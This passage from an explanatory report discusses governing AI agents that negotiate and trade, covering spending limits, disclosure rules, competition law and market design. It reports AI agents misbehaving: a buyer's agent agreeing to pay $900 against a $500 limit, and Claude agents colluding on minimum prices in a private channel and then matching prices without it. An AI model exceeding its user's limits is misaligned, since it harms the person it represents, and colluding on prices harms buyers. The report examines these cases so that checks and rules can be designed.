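In an example from Stanford HAI, a buyer's agent agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone when the buyer wanted to spend $500. A separate program could prevent this by rejecting any deal over the user's limit. Liang and Xu recommend a similar check on profits for weaker models. They deliberately left such controls out of their experiment, and 19.2% of the contracts lost money for one side. This result shows the need for a check but doesn't measure how well one would work.

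A spending limit wouldn't have helped the people Haiku represented in Project Deal, because a poor deal can be well within budget. The limit could even hurt a buyer if the agent revealed it, since the seller would then have little reason to accept less.

#### Disclosure

The EU's AI Act requires developers to make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless it is obvious. Knowing this can change how people behave, as it did for the students in Barak and Costa-Gomes's guessing game.

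Telling people that an agent is an AI also doesn't tell them which model it uses, and that may matter most. Everyone in Project Deal knew that AI agents were doing the trading, but those with the weaker model still didn't notice their disadvantage. Disclosing which model each side used might help more, but none of these experiments tested that.

Disclosure between agents could create risks of its own. When Weis and colleagues gave their small networks information about what kind of opponent they faced, mutual defection replaced cooperation.

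#### Competition law and market rules

Competition law in the United States and the EU forbids rivals to agree on prices, but it generally allows them to charge similar prices if each decides independently after watching the others. The minimum prices that Claude agents agreed on in their private channel look like an ordinary cartel, and the messages would be evidence of it. Anthropic tried only one remedy, removing the channel, which ended the explicit agreement but not the matching prices.

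Investigators with access to the pricing agents could force one to cut its price and see whether the others retaliate, whereas they can't rerun a human manager's decisions. Courts would still have to decide whether retaliation without communication counts as an agreement.

Other proposals would change the market itself. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, consider using auctions to divide resources fairly among agents, partly because they expect unregulated agent markets to increase inequality. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. He wants different institutions to hold different powers, so that a person harmed by many agents' combined decisions can reach someone able to remedy the harm.

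Developers also have to decide how hard an agent should press its user's advantage. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Anthropic has been asking law firms how they defend a client without crushing the other side. An agent that learns only from its user's payoff has no equivalent of the professional rules that limit what lawyers may do for a client.
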